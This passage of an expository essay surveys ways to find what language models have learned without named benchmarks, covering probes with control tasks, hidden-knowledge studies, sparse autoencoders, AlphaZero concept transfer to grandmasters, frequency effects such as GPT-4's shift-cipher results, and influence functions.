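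One reply is that the scientist could start from real text, or from the requests that people make of models. If it hides the total on a real invoice, for example, the original invoice supplies the answer, so the task needs no judge. Starting from requests would cover odd things that people want but benchmark authors overlook, though it would miss abilities that nobody has thought to ask for, which real text might require.

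Parts of this approach already work. Lu and colleagues cite earlier systems that make difficult mathematics questions from existing datasets, with human help, and visual questions from a collection of images. BrainBench uses real abstracts, but people wrote the altered results. These projects started with a known kind of task and made more examples of it from existing material. Gordon and colleagues came closer to finding unnamed tasks by grouping tokens before labeling the groups, but their method only covered patterns that the model had already learned.

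Starting from real text also requires choosing what to hide. If the scientist chooses, it will probably hide things like totals and dates, which it recognizes as answers to questions. If a program hides words at random, most failures will be on words nobody could have predicted. A stronger model could pick out the words that only it predicts well, as in the work of Ahdritz and colleagues, and the scientist could then try to describe what those words have in common. This might reveal tasks that no one had named, but not tasks that the stronger model hasn't learned either.

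## Can the inside of a model show what it has learned?

A model may have learned something that no prompt brings out and no test generated by another model would cover. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The model computes its predictions from these numbers, so they may reveal knowledge that its output doesn't. Researchers can search the activations for a property they can already name, or have a program list recurring patterns and then try to name them.

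### Training a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a model keeps track of which nouns are plural. We run it on several thousand sentences, save its activations at each noun, and label each noun as singular or plural. Then we train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the activations. The simplest kind computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, so the model itself stays the same. If the probe does much better than guessing on new sentences, the activations contain information about number.

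Probes can find knowledge that a network learned without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its activations.

However, a probe needs labels, so somebody has to name the property first, as Karvonen did with chess players' skill.

### When the probe learns the task itself

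A probe may also succeed because it has learned the task itself. If the activations identify each word, a large enough probe can memorize that "cats" is plural and "cat" is singular. It would then score well even if the model had never learned anything about plurals.

To measure this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave probes both a real task and a control task with meaningless answers. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "cat" might be labeled a preposition wherever it appeared. The model can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorize them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

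They tested several probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three do about equally well on parts of speech, but the large network is almost as good at learning random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo has learned. The choice of probe can also affect which part of a model seems to contain the information. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may look better only because it makes individual words easier to identify.

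Selectivity also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too simple because it gives each word one fixed tag. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, and a probe needs the context to tell which. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on the control task, which would have made it the least selective one tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. A probe's control score depends on the model as well as the probe, because the probe can learn random tags only if the model's activations identify the word.

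Researchers still use the measure, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a baseline for probes. But even a perfectly selective probe wouldn't show that the model uses the information, which *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) lists among the standing objections to probing. To find out whether the model uses it, we have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Karvonen did this by adding the direction for skill to his network's activations, and the network won more games.

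### Facts that a model never writes

Probes can also test whether a model has learned more than it expresses. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared what models had learned with what they expressed, using about 1,700 questions. Each question asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a singer's record label or a book's author. The models were Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each.

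They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model, and added the correct answer by hand if it didn't appear. A language model marked each answer as right or wrong. They then measured knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer gets the higher score:

$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(a) > S(\tilde a)\right]$$

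Here $\Omega$ is the set of pairs, $a$ is a right answer, $\tilde a$ is a wrong one, and $S$ is a way of scoring answers. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the right answer scores better and 0 otherwise.

One way to score an answer is to measure the probability that the model would write it. Another is to ask the model whether the answer is correct and measure the probability it gives to "True". Both use only the model's output. For an internal score, Gekhman and colleagues used separate questions to train a linear probe on the model's activations to predict whether an answer was right.

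The question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" shows how these scores can differ. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. Pairing each of the two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Gemma's probabilities ranked three of these pairs correctly, compared with five when scoring by asking Gemma whether each answer was true, and all eight when using the probe.

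For all three models and all four kinds of question, the probe had a higher average $K$ than any score based on the model's output. Its advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Asking the model to check an answer was always the best output-based method, and it is much of the reason the probe's advantage was smaller for Llama. How much knowledge counts as hidden therefore depends on which ways of asking researchers have tried.

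For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't written it once in 1,000 attempts and so would have failed a pass@1,000 test.

The probe can't have supplied these facts, because they weren't in its training data. It probably wasn't just giving higher scores to answers the model assigns high probability, because then an answer the model never writes would have ranked near the bottom. But some of the 9% may be luck. With only four wrong answers, as in the Volvo question, a probe that scored at random would rank a single right answer first one time in five. With 50 wrong answers, that would happen only 2% of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation for the difference in average $K$, because random scores would give an average of only 0.5.

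Using the probe to choose among a model's 1,000 answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers made sure the correct answer was among the choices, accuracy rose to 32.0%. The models could recognize many facts that they couldn't produce, but only somebody who already had the correct answer could make sure it was among the choices.

### A search for truth without labels

An earlier method tried to find what a model takes to be true without any labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, started from the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No". After removing the average difference between activations for "Yes" and "No", they trained a probe to give the two statements probabilities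 $p^+$ and $p^-$ that made this quantity small:

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero if the probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from giving both statements 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.01 on this term, while 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25.

On ten sets of questions, this probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one option. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When the researchers put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy didn't fall.

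But any property that one statement in each pair has and the other lacks can bring the formula to zero, not just truth. If a passage mentions Alice's opinion on each question, for instance, a probe could learn which statement Alice agrees with. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the formula. They also showed experimentally that the method can pick out some other prominent feature instead of knowledge.

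The formula also doesn't determine which side of the division is "true". Burns and colleagues tried both ways and reported the better accuracy, although they described a way to choose without labels in principle. So the method can find a consistent division in a model's activations, but a person still has to supply the questions and work out what the division means.

### Listing features with a sparse autoencoder

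A single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so we can't learn what the model represents by studying its units one at a time. Sparse autoencoders address this problem without needing questions or labels.

A sparse autoencoder assumes that a model can represent a huge number of concepts but needs only a few of them for any one piece of text. It takes a list of activations $x$ with $D$ numbers and rewrites it as a longer list $z$ with $M$ numbers, almost all of them zero. It then tries to rebuild the original from $z$. In a common version,

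$$z = \text{ReLU}\left(\text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)\right)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ calculates a value for each of the $M$ features. TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the model's activations, and $\hat{x}$ adds up the directions of the active features. The $b$ terms are constants, and training adjusts them and both matrices to make the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ as small as possible. For example, if $M$ is 65,000 and $K$ is 50, the network must describe every piece of text with at most 50 of the 65,000 features.

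Training doesn't assign meanings to the features, so researchers work them out from the texts that activate each one most strongly. One feature responds to English text about Byzantine art, to a passage about clashes between the Blues and Greens in Constantinople, and to mentions of the eastern Roman Empire in French and Spanish. The obvious name for it is "Byzantine Empire". There are too many features for people to name by hand, so a language model usually proposes the names. Researchers can check a name by having a model mark which texts fit it and comparing the marks with the feature's activity.

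### Known and unknown concepts

Sparse autoencoders did badly in two large tests in 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained one classifier on a model's activations and another on the features from a sparse autoencoder. The features gave no advantage, even when there were few examples or some labels were wrong. In Wu and colleagues' test of 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected the concepts better than a sparse autoencoder did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better at making a model write about a chosen concept. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

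Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that these tests used sparse autoencoders for the wrong task. In each one, the researcher already knew the concept and wanted to detect it or add it to a model's output. If you have labels for basketball players, you can train a probe on the full activations, whereas a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction loses some of the information. They think the advantage of sparse autoencoders is that they can list concepts the researcher couldn't have specified.

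One of their examples is a study of news headlines. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted how many readers engaged with each headline, and had a language model name those features. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses about engagement than other methods, including asking a language model directly, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

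Other examples show how models work. When a model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before it started the second line, and that line ended in "rabbit". This suggests that the model had planned the rhyme, and experiments that changed its activations confirmed it. When a model added 36 and 59, one active feature represented a sum ending in 5, and another represented adding a number near 40 to a number near 50. Together they gave 95. Few people would have thought to train a probe for either feature.

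Tjuatja and Neubig used a sparse autoencoder to compare the output of two versions of OLMo2, an open language model. They found that the version with 13 billion parameters had learned to use archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would", better than the version with 7 billion. They found this unlabeled task without having to name it first.

I think the distinction between known and unknown concepts is useful, but Peng and colleagues use "unknown" to mean only that the researcher couldn't have named the right concept in advance. The concept may be familiar once it appears on the list. If nobody can describe what activates a feature, the feature will probably get a vague name and a low score, and researchers will pass over it. The method therefore works best for concepts that people have overlooked but can easily recognize.

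### Do the features depend on the training run?

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with the same settings can learn substantially different features if they start from different random numbers. A list of features is a poor guide to what a model has learned if it changes from one training run to the next.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether the method finds the right features, using artificial activations built from known directions. Each activation had 768 numbers and combined about 60 directions. When there were about 3,000 directions, all equally common, the directions a standard sparse autoencoder found had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the true ones (1 is a perfect match). With about 12,000 directions, the similarity fell to 0.18. This is hardly better than chance, because the best match for a true direction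 among 12,000 random ones would have a similarity of about 0.14.

Recovery also got much worse when some directions were far rarer than others. This is a serious problem for finding unlabeled tasks, because many of them are probably rare. Choi and colleagues propose a different training method that recovered nearly all the directions in all 16 of their artificial settings. On real models, it also made the features more consistent between runs. But consistent features aren't necessarily the right ones, and nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check them against.

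Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They argue that if a model builds its activations from a fixed set of features, a small sparse autoencoder should find the most common ones, and larger autoencoders should find those and progressively rarer ones. They tested this on two models that turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with about 4,000 features had matches in all five larger sizes, which went up to about 131,000 features. When they trained autoencoders on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of features matched.

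These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Choi and colleagues, because common features may be stable while rare ones vary. If so, a feature that appears in several runs is more likely to be real, but we can conclude little from a missing feature, because the sparse autoencoder may have been too small to include it.

A feature can also fail to respond when its concept is present. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem, called absorption, in image models. A picture of a tennis racket might activate the feature for "tennis racket" but not the more general one for "tennis". Anyone relying on the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't recognized the sport.

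Random features can also work well for classification. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which part of the network keeps its random starting values. When classifiers could use five features at a time, the partly random versions did only 3–8% worse. The model's activations already contain the information, and with thousands of random directions, some will correlate with it by chance. Good classification results therefore don't show that a sparse autoencoder has found the units the model uses.

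This matters less if researchers use features only to get ideas for what to test. If a feature leads them to suspect that one model handles archaic spelling better than another, they can test both models on it without relying on the feature. Even a partly random list could be useful this way, although more of the ideas it led to would probably be wrong.

### Why a feature is not a task

A feature shows that a model represents something, but not what the model can do with it. The Byzantine Empire feature shows that the model distinguishes text about Byzantium from other text. It doesn't show whether the model can put the emperors in order or explain why the empire fell. Similarly, a feature that responds to addition problems might be just as active when the model gets the sum wrong.

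A single task can also depend on several features. In the 36 + 59 example, the model combined a feature for the last digit with one for the approximate size. A list of features doesn't include the rule for combining them. To find that rule, researchers have to trace how the features affect each other, then test what they find by changing those features, as they did in the rabbit example.

If a model hasn't learned a task at all, its activations may contain no sign of it. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a model's activations, so nothing in its training favors a feature for a rule the model doesn't follow. A probe might still succeed by learning the rule from its labels, a problem that control tasks were meant to detect.

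There can be indirect signs that a model lacks knowledge. One published list of features includes a feature named "Can't answer", and Ahdritz and colleagues found that a small model's activations helped predict which tokens a larger model would be sure about. Such signs might show where knowledge is missing, but not what the missing knowledge is. Comparing the two OLMo2 models did identify a weakness, but only because the larger model was better at the task.

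### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

If a model has learned something useful that people have no word for, we might still be able to learn it from examples, as people learn many tacit skills from each other. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with four current or former world chess champions in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

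They first looked for positions that required something AlphaZero had learned late in training. They compared two versions of AlphaZero, one 75 Elo points stronger than the other, and kept the positions where the two chose different moves.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. For each position, the researchers took the continuation it preferred and several that it rejected as worse. They assumed that some concept explained the preference, and that the concept corresponded to a direction $v$ in the network's activations. They then looked for the simplest direction that separated the continuations:

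$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \geq v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred continuation, and $z_t^{-}$ is the activations after $t$ moves of a rejected one. Minimizing $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, makes most of the entries zero. For concepts to avoid, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

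Many of these directions probably meant nothing or applied to only one position, so the researchers tested whether each could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions for that concept. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. If the concept was useful, the student should learn more from the positions chosen to illustrate it.

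They also checked whether each concept was new. They collected AlphaZero's activations on 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games. They counted a concept as new if the main directions in the activations from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it better than those from the human games.

An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that selecting for teachability removed 97.6% of the concepts and the test for novelty removed 27.1% of the rest, which would leave about 17 of every 1,000 candidates. The novelty test only compares two sets of games as AlphaZero represents them, so an idea that a grandmaster already understands might count as new if it rarely appears in human games.

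In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack the black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board, which takes time and reduces the pressure on the king. The researchers say this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They found the concept hard to name without oversimplifying it, but described it roughly as maneuvering pieces across the whole board.

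The researchers therefore taught the grandmasters with positions instead of explanations. The players first looked for the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and then took another test. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often after the training than before, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans behind them.

The small number of players limits the evidence. The grandmasters may also have improved by getting used to AlphaZero's style, or by learning to distrust the obvious move, rather than by learning specific concepts. For the student network, the researchers could separate learning a concept from general improvement by comparing it with training on random positions, but comparing the grandmasters' results before and after training can't separate the two. The researchers wrote in the 2023 version that the results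 "show" an improvement, but changed this to the more cautious "suggest" in the 2025 version.

Still, the study turned a direction in a network into a lesson for people without anyone having to name the concept. Doing the same for a language model would be harder because its predictions don't come with a search like AlphaZero's, which provides both good and bad continuations and a reliable judgment of which is better. For many tasks in text, though, the next words on the page could supply the right answer.

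### Which representations can become words?

If a language model could describe everything it represents, we could ask it what it has learned. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, studies how much of its processing a model can describe. The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words a given set of activations would make the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

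To build the lens, they calculate how a tiny change to the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would affect the final layer at the same position and every later one. They average these effects over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \geq t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ estimates its typical effect on the final layer. The model's usual last step then turns the result into a score for each token. The lens uses an average because an activation might lead to a word in one prompt for some incidental reason, and the lens is meant to find activations that tend to lead to that word in many contexts.

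When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote the numbers while the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In other tests, the lens showed that the model had noticed a bug in some code and had identified a protein's function from its sequence.

The lens finds only a small part of the model's representations. When the researchers suppressed the ones it finds, the model could still write fluently, understand its input and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to the way people can describe a plan to go shopping but not how their brains control their posture.

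This supports the worry that a model asked to propose tests will overlook many of its own abilities. Skills such as putting adjectives in the right order or recognizing a writer's style may well be automatic, although the researchers didn't test these.

A representation outside this part may still be describable. The basic lens covers only concepts that a single token can express, so it can miss one that takes a phrase. Its results are also mostly unreadable in about the first third of the model's layers. A person who reads the texts that activate a feature may be able to describe it even if the model can't. If no description fits, people could still learn from those texts, as the grandmasters did from AlphaZero's positions.

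## Can the training data tell us what a model will learn?

A model's abilities come from its training text, so we might hope to predict them by studying the text instead of the model. If we knew how often each skill was useful, we could perhaps forecast when, if ever, a model would learn it. Such forecasts work fairly well when researchers put the skills into the data themselves. But in ordinary text, we have to identify a skill before we can count its uses.

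### Forecasting from frequency

Suppose a skill helps to predict one token in 40 million. In 10 trillion tokens of training text, a model would have

$$\frac{10^{13}}{4 \times 10^7} = 250{,}000$$

chances to learn it. If skills of this kind usually take 10,000 uses to learn, the model should learn this one after about 400 billion tokens, or 4% of the way through training. A skill a thousand times rarer would come up only 250 times, and we would expect the model to finish training without it.

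Models tend to learn common things first. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that they learn frequent tokens early and rare ones much later, and *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) found the same order for common and rare knowledge. According to *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether a model can recall it.

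Tokens and facts are easier to count than skills. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) point out that the frequency of a natural task is hard to measure because the task can appear in many different forms. They invented two tasks that ordinary text was unlikely to contain and inserted examples into the training data at chosen rates. In one task, they gave 100 unrelated tokens a hidden order, and each example showed two of the tokens and a label for how they compared. They held out half of the 10,000 examples for testing, so a model had to learn the order to do well on pairs it hadn't been trained on. The other task was modular addition, in which sums wrap around as hours do on a clock.

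Huang and colleagues trained models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on data that contained tasks at different frequencies. The rarest setting had one example every ten batches, which is about one per 42 million tokens, or 5,000 examples over the longest runs. The models learned the tasks in order of frequency, but only the larger ones learned the rare tasks. Models also did worse when the researchers inserted 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one in each batch, although the total number of examples was the same.

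Their explanation is that tasks compete for room in the network. In a simplified version, a network can hold only $N$ features, and each feature's value is its task's frequency multiplied by how much of the task the feature explains. Training keeps the $N$ most valuable features. Suppose that 85% of examples involve a common task and 15% a rare one, and that each task's features explain amounts in the ratio 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The common task's first three features are worth 0.85, 0.21 and 0.09, and the rare task's first two are worth 0.15 and 0.04. A network with room for two features keeps the common task's first two and never learns the rare task, however long it trains. A network with room for three also learns the rare task's main feature.

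The same competition explains the effect of spacing. A small network makes some progress on a rare task each time an example appears, but updates for common tasks then overwrite it. A larger network keeps more of this progress until the next example.

So a skill's frequency in the training data isn't enough to predict whether a model will learn it. We also need to know the model's size, how the examples are spaced, and which other tasks compete for the model's capacity, and nobody has a list of those tasks. The experiment covered only two artificial tasks and no models above 4 billion parameters.

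### Counting what nobody has named

A program has to recognize the uses of a skill to count them. A simple search can find sums written with a plus sign, but it will miss the total at the bottom of an invoice unless its author thought to include invoices. Nobody can write a search for a skill that hasn't been identified.

Forecasting from frequency is a circular way to discover tasks, because it has to start from a list of the tasks we want to discover. The quantization model only partly avoids this problem, because it doesn't identify the skills whose frequencies it predicts.

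For tasks that somebody has named, frequency can still explain a lot. It can reveal weaknesses that would look very strange in a person.

### A cipher that GPT-4 could read only at some settings

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". Someone who can decode a shift of 1 and a shift of 3 can also decode a shift of 2.

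In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested language models on shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They expected the models to decode some shifts better than others because some are far more common in text. People use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers on web forums, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the obvious textbook example. They gave GPT-4 100 ordinary sentences encoded with each of the 25 possible shifts, along with the size of the shift and a worked example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and only 2% with a shift of 2. It decoded at least half of the sentences with a shift of 13, and under 3% for each of the remaining shifts.

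Frequency doesn't perfectly predict performance. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, a public collection of web text, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have differed from C4. Any forecast of a model's abilities based on a substitute for its training data can be wrong for the same reason.

GPT-4's success also depended on how likely the answer was. The researchers took sentences such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" and replaced some words to make unlikely sentences such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled the words of the unlikely sentences. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences but 13% of the shuffled ones, although decoding follows the same steps in both cases.

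They explain this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{cipher text}) \propto P(\text{cipher text} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

If a model had learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor on the right would be zero for every wrong answer, and the second wouldn't matter. But suppose the model hasn't fully learned a few letters, so that the true answer fits the cipher text only ten times better than a wrong one. If the wrong answer is a hundred times more likely as English, the model will give it ten times the probability of the true one. In one of GPT-4's errors, "Copyright Users" became "Prophetic Users".

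Other tasks showed the same pattern. GPT-4 correctly formed a word from the first letters of the words in a list 76% of the time, but from the second letters only 3% of the time. It correctly sorted words into alphabetical order 80% of the time and into reverse alphabetical order 32% of the time. It sorted numbers about equally well into ascending and descending order, which web text mentions about equally often.

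The researchers counted phrases such as "descending order", but they suspect that writers often put numbers in ascending order without saying so. The number of times a task is named can therefore be very different from the number of times it is used.

McCoy and colleagues used simple prompts and claimed only that rare tasks are harder for language models than common ones, not that GPT-4 couldn't do the rare ones.

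### What reasoning changed

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), McCoy and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. The model did about equally well on the common and rare versions of each task. For example, it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters.

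Differences between the common and rare versions returned when the tasks were harder. When every word in a list started with "i", o1 was better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. It decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12, but only when the answers were less likely sentences. For some tasks, it also wrote far more reasoning on the rare version, even when its accuracy was the same on both. The likelihood of the answer still had a strong effect. In the cipher test, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% on the least likely group of sentences to 92% on the most likely.

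Prompts can also help models with rare versions of a task. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that prompts containing a general strategy improved cipher decoding most for the less common shifts, possibly because the prompts included instructions for shifting past the end of the alphabet.

o1 decoded shifts of 12 better than their rarity in web text would suggest, apparently by working out the answer from simpler steps that are common in text, such as counting through the alphabet. For a model that reasons, we would need to identify these steps and find out how common they are, rather than how common the whole task is. Newer models are much stronger than o1 and may no longer show these weaknesses, but they could still have similar ones on harder tasks that nobody has thought to compare.

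### Tracing an answer back to documents

Researchers can also start with something a model does and look for the documents the model learned it from. The direct way is to remove a document, train the model again and compare the two models. Doing this for millions of documents would take far too much computation, so researchers use influence functions to estimate the effect of removing a document.

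An influence function estimates how the loss on a chosen answer would change if one training document had slightly more weight. Let $\theta^*$ be the trained parameters, $L(x, \theta^*)$ the loss on document $x$, and $f$ the loss on the answer. If $\epsilon$ is the extra weight, the influence is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(x) = \left.\frac{df}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x, \theta^*)$$

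The last factor, $\nabla L$, shows how the loss on the document depends on each parameter. The Hessian $H$ describes how the total training loss curves around $\theta^*$. Multiplying $\nabla L$ by $-H^{-1}$ gives the direction and distance the parameters would move if the document had more weight in training. The first factor, $\nabla f$, converts that movement into a change in the loss on the answer. A negative result means more weight on the document would make the answer more likely.

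Suppose a model has one parameter, the number it always predicts, and its loss is half the squared error. If we train it on 1, 2, 3 and 6, it will predict their mean, 3. Its loss on a new example of 5 is then 2. The gradient of the loss is $3 - 6 = -3$ on the training example 6 and $3 - 5 = -2$ on the new example, and the curvature is 1. The influence of the training example is therefore $-(-2)(1)(-3) = -6$.

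Removing the 6 takes away a weight of 1/4, so the formula predicts that the loss on the new example will rise by 6/4, to 3.5. If we train on 1, 2 and 3, the model predicts 2, and the loss is 4.5. The formula correctly predicts an increase but underestimates it, because it treats the effect as proportional to the weight removed. This matters less when each document is a tiny part of the data.

For a language model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, too many to store. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. This involves treating the layers as independent and leaving out some of the parameters, such as those for attention. The basic formula also assumes that training has reached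 a minimum, so researchers use an adapted version for language models.

Grosse and colleagues found that a document's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from the model's text. A page that gives a name and then a description may therefore do little to help a model produce the name when given the description. If order matters in this way, counting how often a fact appears in the training data isn't enough to predict whether a model will learn it.

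### Formulas for slopes, pages for mountains

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to compare how models recall facts with how they solve mathematics problems. They studied two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they used 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 problems involving simple arithmetic, the slope of a line or linear equations.

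Scoring the entire training set for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining, so the researchers scored a sample of 5 million documents (2.5 billion tokens). They then looked for each answer in the 500 most influential documents. They found answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger model, whose questions were more obscure. For the mathematics problems, they found answers only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one.

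The sample contained the answers to many arithmetic steps, but the documents with those answers weren't among the most influential. For the slope problems, the influential documents included formulas and code for calculating a slope. At least one such document was among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope problems with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one.

A document that influenced a model's answer to one slope problem also tended to influence its answers to others with different numbers. Most factual questions didn't show this pattern, and neither did most questions that looked like the mathematics problems but required no reasoning. This suggests that the models had learned a general method for finding slopes instead of memorizing answers.

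However, Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might have relied on rare pages with worked answers that weren't among the 5 million sampled documents, though they think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic. Their results also cover only the pretraining data, but the models that wrote the answers had also been fine-tuned.

### Do influential documents really matter?

One way to check an influence score is to remove the documents it ranks highest and retrain the model. Ruis and colleagues did this with fine-tuning data for a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

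But Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They attribute this to errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and changes in parameters that don't always produce matching changes in behavior. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites further studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of actually changing the data.

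Researchers have since designed stricter tests. The benchmark in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) keeps the training procedure fixed and changes one property of the text at a time, so the researchers know which property caused any difference between models. *Under the Influence* (2026) tests whether influence functions find pretraining documents with a chosen property. The top-ranked documents were relevant on average, but they didn't always have that property. A document may instead share a different feature with the text in question, one that often occurs alongside the chosen property.

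An influence function can be applied to a prediction without first naming the skill behind it. If a model does surprisingly well on some token, the documents that most influenced that prediction might suggest why, as the slope formulas did. A person would then have to test the idea, since the documents could share something irrelevant. This use fits the view in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) that these methods are distinctively valuable for explanation, and that the documents that mattered most in the past aren't necessarily the best to train on next.

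The method is much less useful for a task the model hasn't learned, because a document that makes one answer more likely doesn't necessarily teach the rule.

### Conclusions that no document states

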